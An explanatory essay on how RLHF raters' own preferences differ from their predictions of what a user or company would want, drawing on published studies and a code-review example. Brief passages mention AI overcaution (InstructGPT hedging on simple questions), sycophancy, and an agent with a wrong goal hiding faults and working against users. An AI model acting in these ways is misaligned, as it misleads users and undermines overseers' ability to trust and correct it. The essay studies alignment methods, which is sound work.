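# Whether judgements about what a principal would endorse differ from raters' own views

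## What is the difference between asking what a rater prefers and asking what someone else would want?

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge the systems' answers, and use the judgements to train and test the systems. A rater is usually a stranger to the user who typed the request, and often to the company that runs the product. The user and the company are principals, meaning people or bodies whose wishes the system is supposed to serve. A developer can therefore ask a rater which of two answers they prefer, or ask which of the same two the principal would want.

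A programmer pastes a sixty-line function into a chatbot and writes, "Short and blunt, please. What's wrong with it?" The chatbot drafts two reviews. One lists three faults in three lines: a loop that runs one step too far, a misleading variable name and pointless caching. The other praises the code's structure, then spends six paragraphs explaining the same faults and giving a corrected version for each. The rater who compares them used to teach beginners and likes gentle, thorough reviews. She picks the long one if asked "Which response do you prefer?" but probably the short one if asked "Which response would this user prefer?", since he asked for it, so the two questions put opposite entries into the training data.

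### From a choice to a score

Each of these entries is a preference label, a record that one response beat another. Developers usually turn such labels into behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, raters rank several possible outputs. Second, if more than one rater ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including those no rater saw. Finally, the developer adjusts the AI system to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

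Reward models are used because human judgement is slow. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots using only human judgement. This kind of training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to watch. Contractors instead compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and the reward model scored the rest. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

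The fitting works much like chess ratings. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores that the reward model gives to two responses. The model's predicted probability that a rater picks the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training moves the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. (In the 2017 experiments the score of a clip was the sum of the rewards at each moment in it.)

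*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, collected rankings of outputs for some 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then tuned the language model GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

In the code-review case, a label favouring the long review slightly raises the score of gentle, detailed reviews in general. With enough such labels, the chatbot will tend to write six paragraphs for people who asked for three lines.

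Later steps in the process won't necessarily catch this. For each comparison, Christiano and colleagues stored only the two clips and the rater's choice, not the question she had in mind or whose view she was giving. They allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. But a steady liking for gentle reviews pushes the labels the same way every time, so it isn't random error.

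It is also not always clear which question a rater has answered. Ouyang and colleagues describe raters marking the output "they prefer" and also trying to infer what the user intended. Coyne argues that vague instructions leave raters unsure whose standards to apply.

### The rater's view, the rater's prediction and the principal's view

Here, O stands for the rater's own view, the answer to "which do you prefer?" P is the rater's prediction of the principal's view, the answer to "which would this user want?" T is the principal's actual view, which is what the programmer says or picks when asked.

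Comparing the rater's own answer (O) with their prediction of the principal's answer (P) shows whether the two questions get different answers from the same rater. Comparing P with the principal's actual answer (T) shows whether the prediction is right. Comparing O with T shows whether the rater and principal agree in the first place, regardless of how well the rater predicts.

When there are only two responses to choose from, at least two of the letters have to match. If the programmer does want the blunt review, that leaves four possibilities:

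| Rater's own view (O) | Rater's prediction (P) | Programmer's view (T) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| blunt | blunt | blunt | They share a taste |
| gentle | gentle | blunt | The rater takes her own taste for his |
| gentle | blunt | blunt | The rater sets her taste aside and predicts correctly |
| blunt | gentle | blunt | They share a taste, but she wrongly thinks he wants cushioning |

Projection means letting one's own view shift one's estimate of what someone else wants. Recording only O and P isn't enough to distinguish projection from shared taste, because in both cases the rater gives the same answer twice. A small gap between O and P might mean that raters can speak for users, but it might equally mean that they considered only their own point of view.

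A small gap between a rater's O and P shows that the second question changed few of her answers, but measuring how accurate either set of answers is requires T. Suppose she judges 100 pairs and her O and P differ on only 5 of them. Her predictions can do better or worse than her own preferences only on those 5 pairs. If her own preferences match the users' choices on 90 pairs, her predictions match on between 85 and 95. If her own preferences match on 55, her predictions match on between 50 and 60.

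A large gap between O and P isn't proof of accuracy either. A rater who has a wrong stereotype of programmers will produce one.

The rater's predictions have to be compared with users' choices pair by pair, because totals can also mislead. Suppose she predicts that users will want the short review in 60 of the 100 pairs, and users do pick the short review in 60. She could still be wrong on as many as 80 pairs, if the two sets of 60 share only 20.

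T is also harder to collect than O or P, because the rater is available to answer questions but the programmer has gone back to work. Few studies of AI training record all three for the same items, and much of the useful evidence comes from other fields, such as medicine, where researchers could ask both the patient and the person guessing what the patient would want.

O can still be the right thing to collect. When the rater is the user, O and T are the same. A developer may also recruit raters as a representative sample of the public and let them decide how the system should behave, which Coyne calls the authority model. In that case, the developer wants the raters' own views. The problem arises when a developer collects O but treats it as T.

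A rater asked what someone else would want also has to know who that person is. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) frames alignment as getting agents to behave in line with the user's intentions, which is clear enough for a private user of a private tool. But suppose the chatbot is part of an online course for beginners, and the programmer wants a short review while the company behind the course wants every review to be patient and complete. A rater who picks the longer review has predicted the company's preference correctly and the programmer's wrongly. The question "what would the principal want?" has no single answer until someone tells her which principal counts.

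### What "would endorse" can mean

Even with one principal, "What would he endorse?" is ambiguous. It can mean what he would choose now, what he would approve of after reflection or with fuller information, or what would be good for him. People switch between these readings without noticing, which does no harm in easy cases because they all lead to the same response. In the code review, only a few more details would make them lead to different responses.

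On the first reading, the programmer endorses the three-line review, because he asked for it and would pick it if shown both.

Now suppose his function also passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so an attacker could read the whole database. The three-line review doesn't mention this, but he would still choose it today because he doesn't know about the flaw. Once he learned of it, he would want a fourth line pointing it out. He still wouldn't want the six paragraphs, because he would still prefer bluntness. So with fuller information, he would approve of a review that neither draft offers.

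What would be good for him may be different again. Perhaps he keeps making the same loop error because nobody has ever explained it to him, and the long review would make him a better programmer. He could hear this argument, think it over for a week and still say no: he wants to ship the thing, and he isn't trying to improve. In that case the gentle review might be good for him although he would endorse it neither now nor on reflection. (Someone who holds that a person's good just is what he would want if fully informed won't accept this last step, and for them the second and third readings collapse into one.)

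The readings differ in how one could check them. To find out what the programmer would choose now, we can ask him. To find out what he would approve of on reflection, someone has to tell him about the hole, give him time and ask again, which means deciding how much information and time to give him. Asking him can't settle what is good for him. T, as defined above, is an answer to the first reading unless a study informs people before asking them.

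Raters probably project more of their own taste onto a reading that is harder to check. For example, a rater who likes gentle reviews will struggle to claim that a man who wrote "short and blunt" would choose six paragraphs, but she can quite easily persuade herself that he would be grateful for them later.

Working pipelines mix the readings. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt, which sounds like the first reading, but also to consider implicit intentions such as truthfulness, and possible harm. These additions are a sensible precaution, because training on what people like at the moment of reading can produce sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) classes sycophancy as a case where human ratings are the wrong target. But with these additions, a single label may combine a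 guess about what the user presently wants with a judgement about what the user ought to get, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

### Approval-directed agents

The idea of building an AI around a person's predicted approval traces fairly clearly to Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 experiments with video clips. His blog post *Approval directed agents* (2014) imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano offered this as an alternative to agents that pursue a goal of their own. Hugh need not rate anything in practice, so he can oversee many Arthurs at once. A mistake in the set-up should also do limited damage. If Hugh had judged carelessly, Arthur would behave carelessly, whereas an agent with a slightly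 wrong goal has reason to hide the fault and work against its users.

This is the second reading of "endorse". A follow-up, *Abstract approval-direction* (2015), has the agent maximise the extent to which its operator, Hugh, would consider an action good "upon reflection". Christiano saw that very long reflection might change Hugh, leaving him with priorities he would not recognise today. Christiano preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours of reflection, which stays close to ordinary life.

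He also acknowledged that what a person approves of can differ from what is good. A chess program should make good moves, but an approval-directed one makes moves that Hugh thinks are good. Its decisions are therefore only as good as those of the weaker decision-maker, Hugh or Arthur.

RLHF resembles this scheme, but the 2017 agents maximised predicted reward summed over time, while Arthur judges each action by that action's rating alone. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closer to Christiano's proposal, which they cite as a similar target to their own. They train agents one step at a time on a reward that can include an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be.

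For raters, the most important difference is who does the judging. Hugh is both the judge and the person whose wishes count, so O and T coincide for him, and Arthur makes the only prediction in the story. In a commercial pipeline, a contractor is the judge, and the programmer whose wishes count takes no part in the judging.

Steven Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) returns to the proposal and discusses two difficulties that Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, raised in 2018. The first is that the human supervisor can't inspect every plan, so the system needs a learned substitute, which may not match the real person. The second is that the substitute is limited to what the supervisor knew. Both difficulties apply to a reward model trained on a contractor's labels, but there the first can arise before any machine learning begins, because the contractor's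 idea of the programmer may be inaccurate.

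## Whose view do developers tell raters to give?

The contractor who compares the two code reviews has never met the programmer, so she has only his prompt and whatever the developer told her about the task. Coyne argues that developers use raters for three different jobs and seldom say which.

### Three jobs for a rater

One job a rater can have is to stand in for the system's designers, who can't judge every output themselves. Coyne calls this the extension model. The rater tries to answer as the designers would, and they can overrule any label they disagree with, because her labels are only guesses at their judgement.

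In the evidence model, the rater tells the designers something they don't already know, so they would lose information by ignoring her. This might be a fact, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.

In the third job, the authority model, the raters decide. Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor has any standing to do this. He thinks a random or representative group might, if the company has agreed to accept its decisions. The group's verdict then counts because of who its members are, and it can settle a question that has no correct answer.

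Each job calls for different questions, different hiring and different checks on the labels:

| The rater's job | A question that fits | Whom to hire | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | "Which best fits company policy?" | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own labels, or with other raters' |
| Give evidence about a fact | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | People who know the subject | See whether raters agree with each other |
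| Give evidence about a community's views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Neither check fits, since a community can really be divided |
| Exercise authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A random or representative sample | Neither check fits, since representatives may disagree |

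Suppose 60 raters out of 100 call a joke offensive. If they are a representative sample and the developer wants to know what the community thinks, the developer should keep the 60% figure as the finding. If the raters are standing in for the designers, the developer can treat the other 40 answers as noise and record "offensive". If the question were instead about the dose of a medicine, a 60–40 split would mean that many raters were wrong.

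The authority model requires raters' own views, while the extension model requires their judgements about what the company, as principal, would endorse. A developer can collect evidence about a community by polling a representative sample for their own views or by asking people to predict what most others think. For a factual question, neither the rater's taste nor the user's wishes are relevant.

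Working out what this particular programmer wants doesn't quite match any of the three jobs. It is closest to giving evidence about a community's views, where the community is one person. If so, the proper way to check the raters' labels is to ask the programmer. Agreement among raters wouldn't be enough, because ten contractors could all agree that he wants cushioning and all be wrong. Nor would agreement with the designers' labels, unless the designers had asked him.

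### Why extension and authority don't mix

Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority flatly inconsistent. Representatives of the public have authority only if they speak independently of the company. But a company that wants raters to extend its judgement will hire people who agree with it, coach them with worked examples and overrule them when they disagree, all of which takes away their independence.

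Suppose a company draws 100 people at random to decide whether its chatbot should discuss a disputed election. Forty of them disagree with the company's staff, so it drops them as unreliable. The remaining 60 are no longer a random sample of the public, and their unanimous verdict is the company's own opinion. Coyne worries that a developer could still advertise the result as the public's decision, and so appear to hand over responsibility for any harm while keeping control of the decision.

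If the company sincerely wants whatever the public wants, a rater who follows the company's wishes also defers to the public, and the conflict seems to go away. Coyne accepts a similar argument for extension and evidence. If the designers aim to follow community standards, raters can serve them by tracking the community, and the company should hire people for their knowledge of the community rather than of the designers.

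The move helps less with authority. A company that wants the public's decision to stand has to stop screening and overruling people, and then it is no longer using the extension model. Coyne compares this to a government that sets up an independent agency and then does not interfere with it.

He is more relaxed about combining authority with evidence. Juries do something like this. We accept their verdicts partly because they tend to be right and partly because the jurors are ordinary people picked at random.

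### What OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind told their raters

Early published work on training language models from human feedback mostly fits the extension model. Coyne cites a 2019 project whose researchers gave raters about 100 of their own example comparisons, and a 2020 project on summarising text whose researchers defined a good summary by their own judgement.

OpenAI's InstructGPT project (2022) screened raters for agreement with its researchers. The researchers flagged texts for sensitive content and ranked some outputs, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on both tests. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. Once the work began, the researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

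OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Some of those preferences seem to have affected the model's answers. The researchers had told raters to reward epistemic humility (a willingness to admit uncertainty), and they suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with a fairly clear answer.

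Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, largely because of that quotation. But the researchers listed other influences alongside their own, including the preferences of the raters and of the customers whose prompts they used. OpenAI also emphasised the user's intention in its instructions to raters. It defined a helpful output as one that follows that intention, including by answering the question the user meant to ask even if he had asked it badly. It told raters to skip a prompt if they really couldn't tell what the user wanted.

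InstructGPT looks like the nested case, where the designers themselves want users to get what they intend. By Coyne's reasoning, OpenAI should then have hired people who are good at judging what users intend. It instead used a ranking test that favoured people who agreed with the researchers. These will often be the same people, but where the researchers misjudge what users intend, the test favours raters who misjudge it in the same way.

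OpenAI acknowledged that raters might misjudge what a user intended, but it still measured success mainly by what raters preferred. Raters marked the intent as unclear for about 8% of the test prompts, but this figure doesn't measure how often they were confidently wrong about the rest.

It is hard to tell how much the screening mattered. OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without screening them, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did. This is mildly reassuring, but GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so the comparison is much easier than the one between a blunt review and a gentle one. The unscreened raters, like the screened ones, also weren't the users.

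Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in its 2022 work on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Its researchers wrote, in a passage Coyne quotes, that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They banned a few people for very poor work but didn't filter raters by agreement. They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, and hoped that labels from a diverse crowd would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

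Coyne counts Anthropic's labelling as the evidence model, though it isn't obvious what the labels are evidence of. A crowdworker who reads "helpful" as she sees fit may be reporting what she likes, what she thinks most people would like, or what she considers useful whether or not anyone likes it. The authority model doesn't fit any better, since Anthropic didn't pick its crowdworkers to represent the public. Coyne also points out that the company ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which would have let some of its own judgement influence the labels.

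Also in 2022, DeepMind asked raters a narrower kind of question for its chatbot Sparrow. They judged whether a response had broken a particular rule, such as a ban on threatening statements or on financial advice. Coyne again sees evidence here, because a rater can correctly tell whether a reply contains financial advice, whatever her own taste.

A rater can also answer correctly without considering what the user wants. Someone who asks a chatbot which pension fund to choose presumably wants financial advice. If a rule forbids such advice, a rater who marks it as a violation has applied the rule properly, and whoever wrote the rule has already decided that the user's wish doesn't count. Coyne similarly observes that in Constitutional AI, where a language model applies written principles in place of human raters, the designers' preferences come in when they choose the principles. That description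 seems to suit Sparrow better than "evidence" alone.

Coyne's examples of authority are methods for combining labels rather than instructions to raters. One is jury learning, a 2022 proposal in which a developer models each rater separately and then chooses which groups, in what proportions, should decide how a system classifies a comment. The developer doesn't have to tell the raters anything new, but it still picks the jury, so the independence Coyne asks for depends on how fairly it picks.

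Large developers publish little about what they now tell their raters, so outsiders mostly can't check whether a company asks raters to think about the user, the company or themselves. All the rater instructions quoted in Coyne's 2026 survey come from 2022 or earlier, and he says technical reports often give only partial reasons for their choices, or none. The 2022 papers may therefore be a poor guide to current practice.

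### "Helpful, truthful, and harmless"

For its final evaluations, OpenAI asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne cites this as an example of an instruction too vague about whose standards apply. Raters could follow company policy, their own understanding of the words or the community's. Different raters will choose differently, so the training data will mix answers to different questions. Coyne calls this fragmentation and thinks many if not most published instructions have the same problem. He suggests it may help explain why raters so often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

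In the code review, the former teacher can call the long version more helpful because it explains and corrects each fault, or just as easily choose the short one because the programmer asked for it. Both reviews are truthful. The word "harmless" might even lead her back to the gentle one, since OpenAI's explanation of the word included treating people with kindness.

Coyne is slightly unfair to OpenAI here, because the company explained what it meant by "helpful". It told raters that helpful outputs follow the user's intention and that answers shouldn't be overly long, so a careful rater would probably choose the short review.

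But OpenAI also told raters to decide borderline cases by asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help with the task. This puts the rater in the programmer's position but leaves open whether she should apply her own taste. If she does, she picks the gentle review, because she would rather receive it. OpenAI therefore asked raters to follow the user's intention in general, but something close to their own preference when the choice was difficult. Difficult choices are probably also where a rater's taste can most affect the label.

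OpenAI asked raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A rater could therefore form the same opinion of what a user wanted both times and give opposite labels.

Even a rater who tries hard to think about the user may have little information about them. OpenAI's raters couldn't see where a prompt came from or where the answer would be used. The company at one point asked them whether outputs were potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Guessing what a user wants from a single prompt can also take a fair amount of speculation.

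A rater may also have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion, make up a preference on the spot, or understand the same question differently. When they removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers from two datasets of human feedback, the majority's verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

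Ghafouri and colleagues treat inconsistency in raters' answers as a sign that the answers may not be preferences, but vague instructions could also cause some of it. A rater who applies her own standards on Monday and the company's on Tuesday will look inconsistent even if she is sure about both.

### What raters take the task to be

Giving raters a clearer question should help, but they don't always answer the question they are given. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare clips of a vehicle moving around a grid, where it could collect coins and try to reach a goal. People could compare two clips by the points the vehicle earned in each, or by how good its decisions were. By the second measure, a clip of a vehicle on the best route to the goal can rank higher even if the vehicle has earned fewer points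 so far.

The researchers tried to move people towards particular standards, and training people in a standard brought their answers close to it. Changing only the question also helped, but the effect was statistically significant only for some standards in some settings. For one of the standards, the training didn't carry over to a different task, possibly because the training had tired people out. Nobody in these experiments had to guess another person's wishes, so the results are only a loose guide to rating chatbots. They do suggest that replacing "do you prefer" with "would the user prefer" may not be enough on its own.

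Raters also have to satisfy their employer. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label data for other firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and on 24 interviews with annotators, managers, engineers and others in the industry. Earlier research had mostly attributed biased labels to annotators' personal views. Miceli and her co-authors found that clients' priorities strongly shaped the labels, and that annotators largely accepted this as normal.

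In Sofia, one team outlined the damage in photographs of cars and graded how severe it was. The client had sent a document with step-by-step instructions. When annotators drew or graded things differently, the company called them in for "alignment meetings" so that everyone would interpret the pictures in the same way. The man who briefed the team and checked its work every day didn't know what the client wanted the pictures for, and hadn't asked. (The client also asked the researchers not to publish its exact labels, which it saw as a strategic advantage. Chatbot developers may keep their guidelines private for similar reasons.)

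In one project at the Buenos Aires company, the client supplied no categories, so the team had to invent its own classes for counting and classifying vehicles at a petrol station. It quickly settled on five, then ran into questions such as whether an SUV is a car and whether ambulances need their own class. Several people worried that they didn't know exactly what the client expected. So even when annotators were free to use their own judgement, they tried to work out the client's. They had good reason to, because the project was a trial for winning a large contract.

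This evidence is about images, and deciding where a scratch ends is much less a matter of taste than deciding whether a review is too blunt. Miceli and colleagues also chose companies with clear hierarchies, partly because they expected it to be easier to trace who had made each decision there. Freelancers on a crowdwork website may behave differently. But OpenAI's raters also worked for pay, and OpenAI had picked them partly for agreeing with it. If they behaved like the annotators in Sofia and Buenos Aires, a rater asked what the user wants may instead answer what OpenAI thinks the user wants, and the label would then reflect the wrong principal's view.

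Knowing that an answer will train an AI system can also change the answer. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. A person who only cared about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers they find unfair.

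Each participant responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half apparently from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and did not tell the other 103 this. Both groups accepted fair offers, of $4 to $6, about equally often, but the people who thought they were training an AI refused more offers of $3 or less. If training made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred.

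The participants may just have wanted better offers from the AI later. So in a second experiment, the researchers told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group still refused more unfair offers than the control group, and the researchers found no difference between this group and one training an AI for themselves. Treiman and her co-authors concluded that people are willing to pay to make AI fair.

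They risked little money, though. The bonus was 5% of what a participant earned in one randomly chosen round, so refusing a $3 offer put at most 15 cents at risk. Some of the people training an AI may also have behaved more fairly because they felt watched. In every round, they saw a picture of a webcam with a caption about the training, and the control group didn't.

Later results make the motive harder to identify. TRIADS, a university institute that helped fund the project, reports that people behaved in much the same way when the researchers told them that nobody in the study would meet the AI, so it is difficult to see whom they were helping. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five studies in which people changed their behaviour to teach an AI. WashU's news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* adds that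 the change persisted after the researchers told people that the training was over. Kool cautioned in the article that the team hadn't asked participants about their motives, and that the set-up might simply have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers.

People's choices shifted when they believed that an AI would learn from them, whatever their motive. A bargaining game for small sums differs greatly from rating chatbot answers, and the effect may not be the same size in rating. But the shift does mean that a rater doesn't have a single fixed view. "Which would I like to receive?" and "which should a chatbot learn to give?" are both questions about her own opinion, and the wording that Coyne suggests for the authority model is a direct form of the second question.

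Many of the annotators in Sofia knew too little about machine learning to think in these terms, but someone who compares a chatbot's answers all day can hardly avoid it. The former teacher might be happy with the blunt review herself, know that the programmer asked for it, and still pick the gentle one because she thinks chatbots should be kind to people.

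## Do the same raters answer the two questions differently?

People who answer both kinds of question about the same item sometimes give different answers. It is harder to say how often the former teacher would, because the closest studies asked raters what members of a political group would find offensive, or which chatbot answer would be best for the world, rather than what a particular user wanted. People also contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice, so some of the difference would appear even if changing the question had no effect.

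### Guessing what offends the other party

Vicarious annotation means asking raters how another person or group would label an item. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, tried it on comments on YouTube news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They recruited 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents living in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person judged whether a comment offended them and whether it would offend members of each of the other two groups.

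The researchers collected labels for 2,310 comments, including 600 that mentioned guns and 600 that mentioned abortion. They aimed for 20 raters per comment, with at least six from each political group. Their data include all three relevant answers, though for groups rather than individuals. When a Democrat predicts what Republicans will find offensive, her own label is O, her prediction is P, and the Republicans' own labels are T.

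One comment called for Donald Trump and everyone involved in "the insurrection" to go to prison. Most Republican raters found it offensive. They predicted that Democrats wouldn't, so their prediction about Democrats differed from their own view. They also predicted that Independents would find it offensive, as they did, but most Independents didn't.

Simple percentages of agreement would have given Weerasooriya and his co-authors a misleading comparison of the groups across all the comments, because two groups that both call most comments harmless will often agree by chance.

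They therefore used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. When raters gave their own views, the closest agreement was between Democrats and Independents, with a kappa of 0.43. If each group had called half the comments offensive, a kappa of 0.43 would mean they agreed on about 71.5% of them.

Democrats and Independents predicted each other's labels reasonably well, but both did poorly at predicting what Republicans would find offensive. Republicans were the worst predictors, less accurate than Independents at predicting Democrats' labels and less accurate than Democrats at predicting Independents' labels.

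Democrats and Independents nevertheless agreed closely with each other about what would offend Republicans. Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that a company that employed only Democrats and Independents would find their judgements about Republicans fairly consistent, and might wrongly conclude that they were accurate.

These results mostly compare one group's majority verdict with another's. They don't show how often a rater's own label for a comment differed from his or her prediction, which is what we most want to know. The researchers released every rater's labels, though, so others can calculate it.

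Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalysed the same labels and found some indirect evidence that raters answer the two questions differently. They measured how far the members of each group agreed among themselves. Republicans agreed with one another more when they predicted other groups' reactions than when they gave their own, on all three measures. Democrats did too when they predicted for Independents. If everyone had repeated their own view, agreement would have stayed the same, so at least some raters must have given different answers to the two questions.

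The different answers were not clearly better. Pandita and colleagues found that Independents predicted each party's labels better than the opposing party did. Independents' majority prediction about Republicans matched the Republicans' own majority with a score of 0.354, where 0 again means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But when non-Republicans gave their own views, their majority matched the Republicans' own majority slightly better, at 0.394.

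The comparison is uneven because the second figure pools Democrats with Independents, and the majority view of a larger group is more stable. Still, it provides no evidence that asking Independents to think like Republicans brought the labels closer to what Republicans thought.

Some of the poor match may also come from the Republicans' own labels. For some comments only six Republicans gave their view, so one person changing sides could alter the majority. Republicans also agreed with one another somewhat less than Democrats or Independents did, which would make their view as a group harder to predict, although the difference could be due to chance.

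This evidence applies only loosely to the code review. The researchers chose groups known for misunderstanding each other, while the former teacher has no quarrel with programmers. Her programmer also told her something about what he wants, whereas a YouTube comment about abortion contains no hint of how a Republican reader will take it. Both differences should make her predictions better. But she has to predict one man's wishes, and even if she knew exactly what most programmers like, she would sometimes be wrong about him. Also, the latest comments date from August 2022, and what offends each party may have changed since.

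### Best for me and best for the world

In 2025, OpenAI released a larger set of paired answers about chatbot responses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) added to it the criteria that participants thought a good response should meet.

The participants came from 19 countries. Each saw up to 20 prompts at a time from an imaginary user, mostly on contested subjects, with four possible responses to each. A language model had written the responses to reflect different points of view. Participants first marked any response they considered unacceptable. They then ranked the four by their own values and preferences, and explained the ranking. Finally, they ranked the four again by what would be best for the world, and explained that ranking too. In total, 1,012 people produced 18,384 pairs of rankings for 1,078 prompts.

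Hitzig and colleagues focus on the criteria and don't report how often the two rankings differed. The data are public, so anyone could calculate this. Until someone does, a few examples can at least show what the differences look like.

The first prompt in the data asks whether people should stop eating beef. Response A lists environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and leaves the decision to the reader. Response B stresses personal freedom, C defends beef as part of many cultures' heritage, and D argues that people should definitely stop. Fourteen people ranked them, and eight gave exactly the same ranking both times. The other six changed something:

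| Ranking by personal preference | Ranking by what is best for the world | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C > D | A = B > C > D | B joined A at the top |
| B > A > C > D | A = B > C > D | A joined B at the top |
| B > A > C > D | A = B = C > D | A and C joined B at the top |
| A = B > C = D | A > B > C = D | A moved ahead of B |
| B > C = D > A | B > A = C > D | A moved up and D fell to last |
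| C > B > A > D | A > D > B > C | A replaced C, which fell to last |

Most of these changes are small, and only one person replaced the top choice outright. A reward model learns from pairs, so it is also useful to compare the rankings pair by pair. In 73 cases, a participant placed one of two responses above the other in both rankings. The order reversed in six of these cases, five of which came from the person in the last row.

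That person's answers are a little odd. He or she marked D as unacceptable because it tells people what they must do, but then ranked it second best for the world. There may be a good reason for this, but it could also be carelessness. With only 14 people, one careless participant can account for nearly all the reversals.

The same 14 people also ranked responses to a question about whether illegal immigrants take jobs from citizens. This time only six gave the same ranking twice, and four changed their top choice. Two of the four had personally preferred a response that firmly answered "no", one of them because it was direct. When ranking for the world, both chose a response that set out the arguments on each side. This looks much more like raters setting aside their own taste for a straight answer because they thought a chatbot that talks to everyone should be more neutral.

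Across the first four prompts in the data, these 14 people gave the same ranking for both questions in 30 of 56 cases and changed their top choice in eight. Four of them never changed a ranking, and three changed every one. So whether the two answers differ may depend as much on the rater as on the prompt. These cases are only an illustration and can't be used to estimate a rate for the other thousand or so prompts.

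Even a reliable rate wouldn't fully answer our question, because "best for the world" doesn't mean "what this user wants". Someone who asks for the case against eating beef presumably wants that case, and a rater could know this while thinking that a balanced response would do more good. We can also ask a programmer which review he prefers, but nobody can confirm for us which response is best for the world. In both rankings, participants give their own opinions, either about what they like or about what would be good.

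Participants didn't all understand "best for the world" the same way, either. Some considered the effects on society. Others seem to have considered what most people would like or agree with, which is closer to a prediction. One participant, explaining a world ranking for a scene in a dating game, wrote about what would be useful to somebody who wanted such a text, which is very nearly the question about the user that OpenAI hadn't asked.

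The personal rankings are also an imperfect guide to what a user would say. Participants reported how likely they would be to ask a chatbot each question, and in 41% of cases they chose "not at all likely". Many of the personal rankings therefore come from people who didn't expect to ask the question themselves.

Another problem is that the personal ranking always came first. Participants had just put four responses in order and explained why, so they may have kept the same order the second time because it was fresh in their minds or because repeating it was quicker. One person explained both beef rankings in exactly the same words. This person may have sincerely thought the same response was best on both counts, but we can't tell.

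The fixed order could also have had the opposite effect. Someone who has just ranked four responses and has to rank them again may assume the researchers expect a different answer and look for something to change. If OpenAI had asked half the participants for the world ranking first, we could see how much the order mattered.

### How often do people contradict themselves?

A difference between a rater's own preferences and her answers about the user's is informative only if it is larger than the difference between her answers when she is asked for her own preferences twice. Suppose that, for each of 100 pairs of reviews, the former teacher says which she prefers and then which the user would prefer, and her answers differ on 30 pairs. If she also changes her answer on 30 pairs when asked twice which she prefers, the result doesn't show that she can separate her own taste from the user's.

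*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal details about their users, includes a small test of this kind. Participants took questions they had previously asked ChatGPT and compared two new responses to each, one of which drew on their personal details. They could rate either response slightly or much better, or the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

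The raters preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had originally called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

These people were judging responses to their own questions, so they can't have been unsure what the user wanted, yet they failed to repeat about a third of their choices. Not all of these changes were reversals, since they include cases where someone first preferred one response and later found the two about the same.

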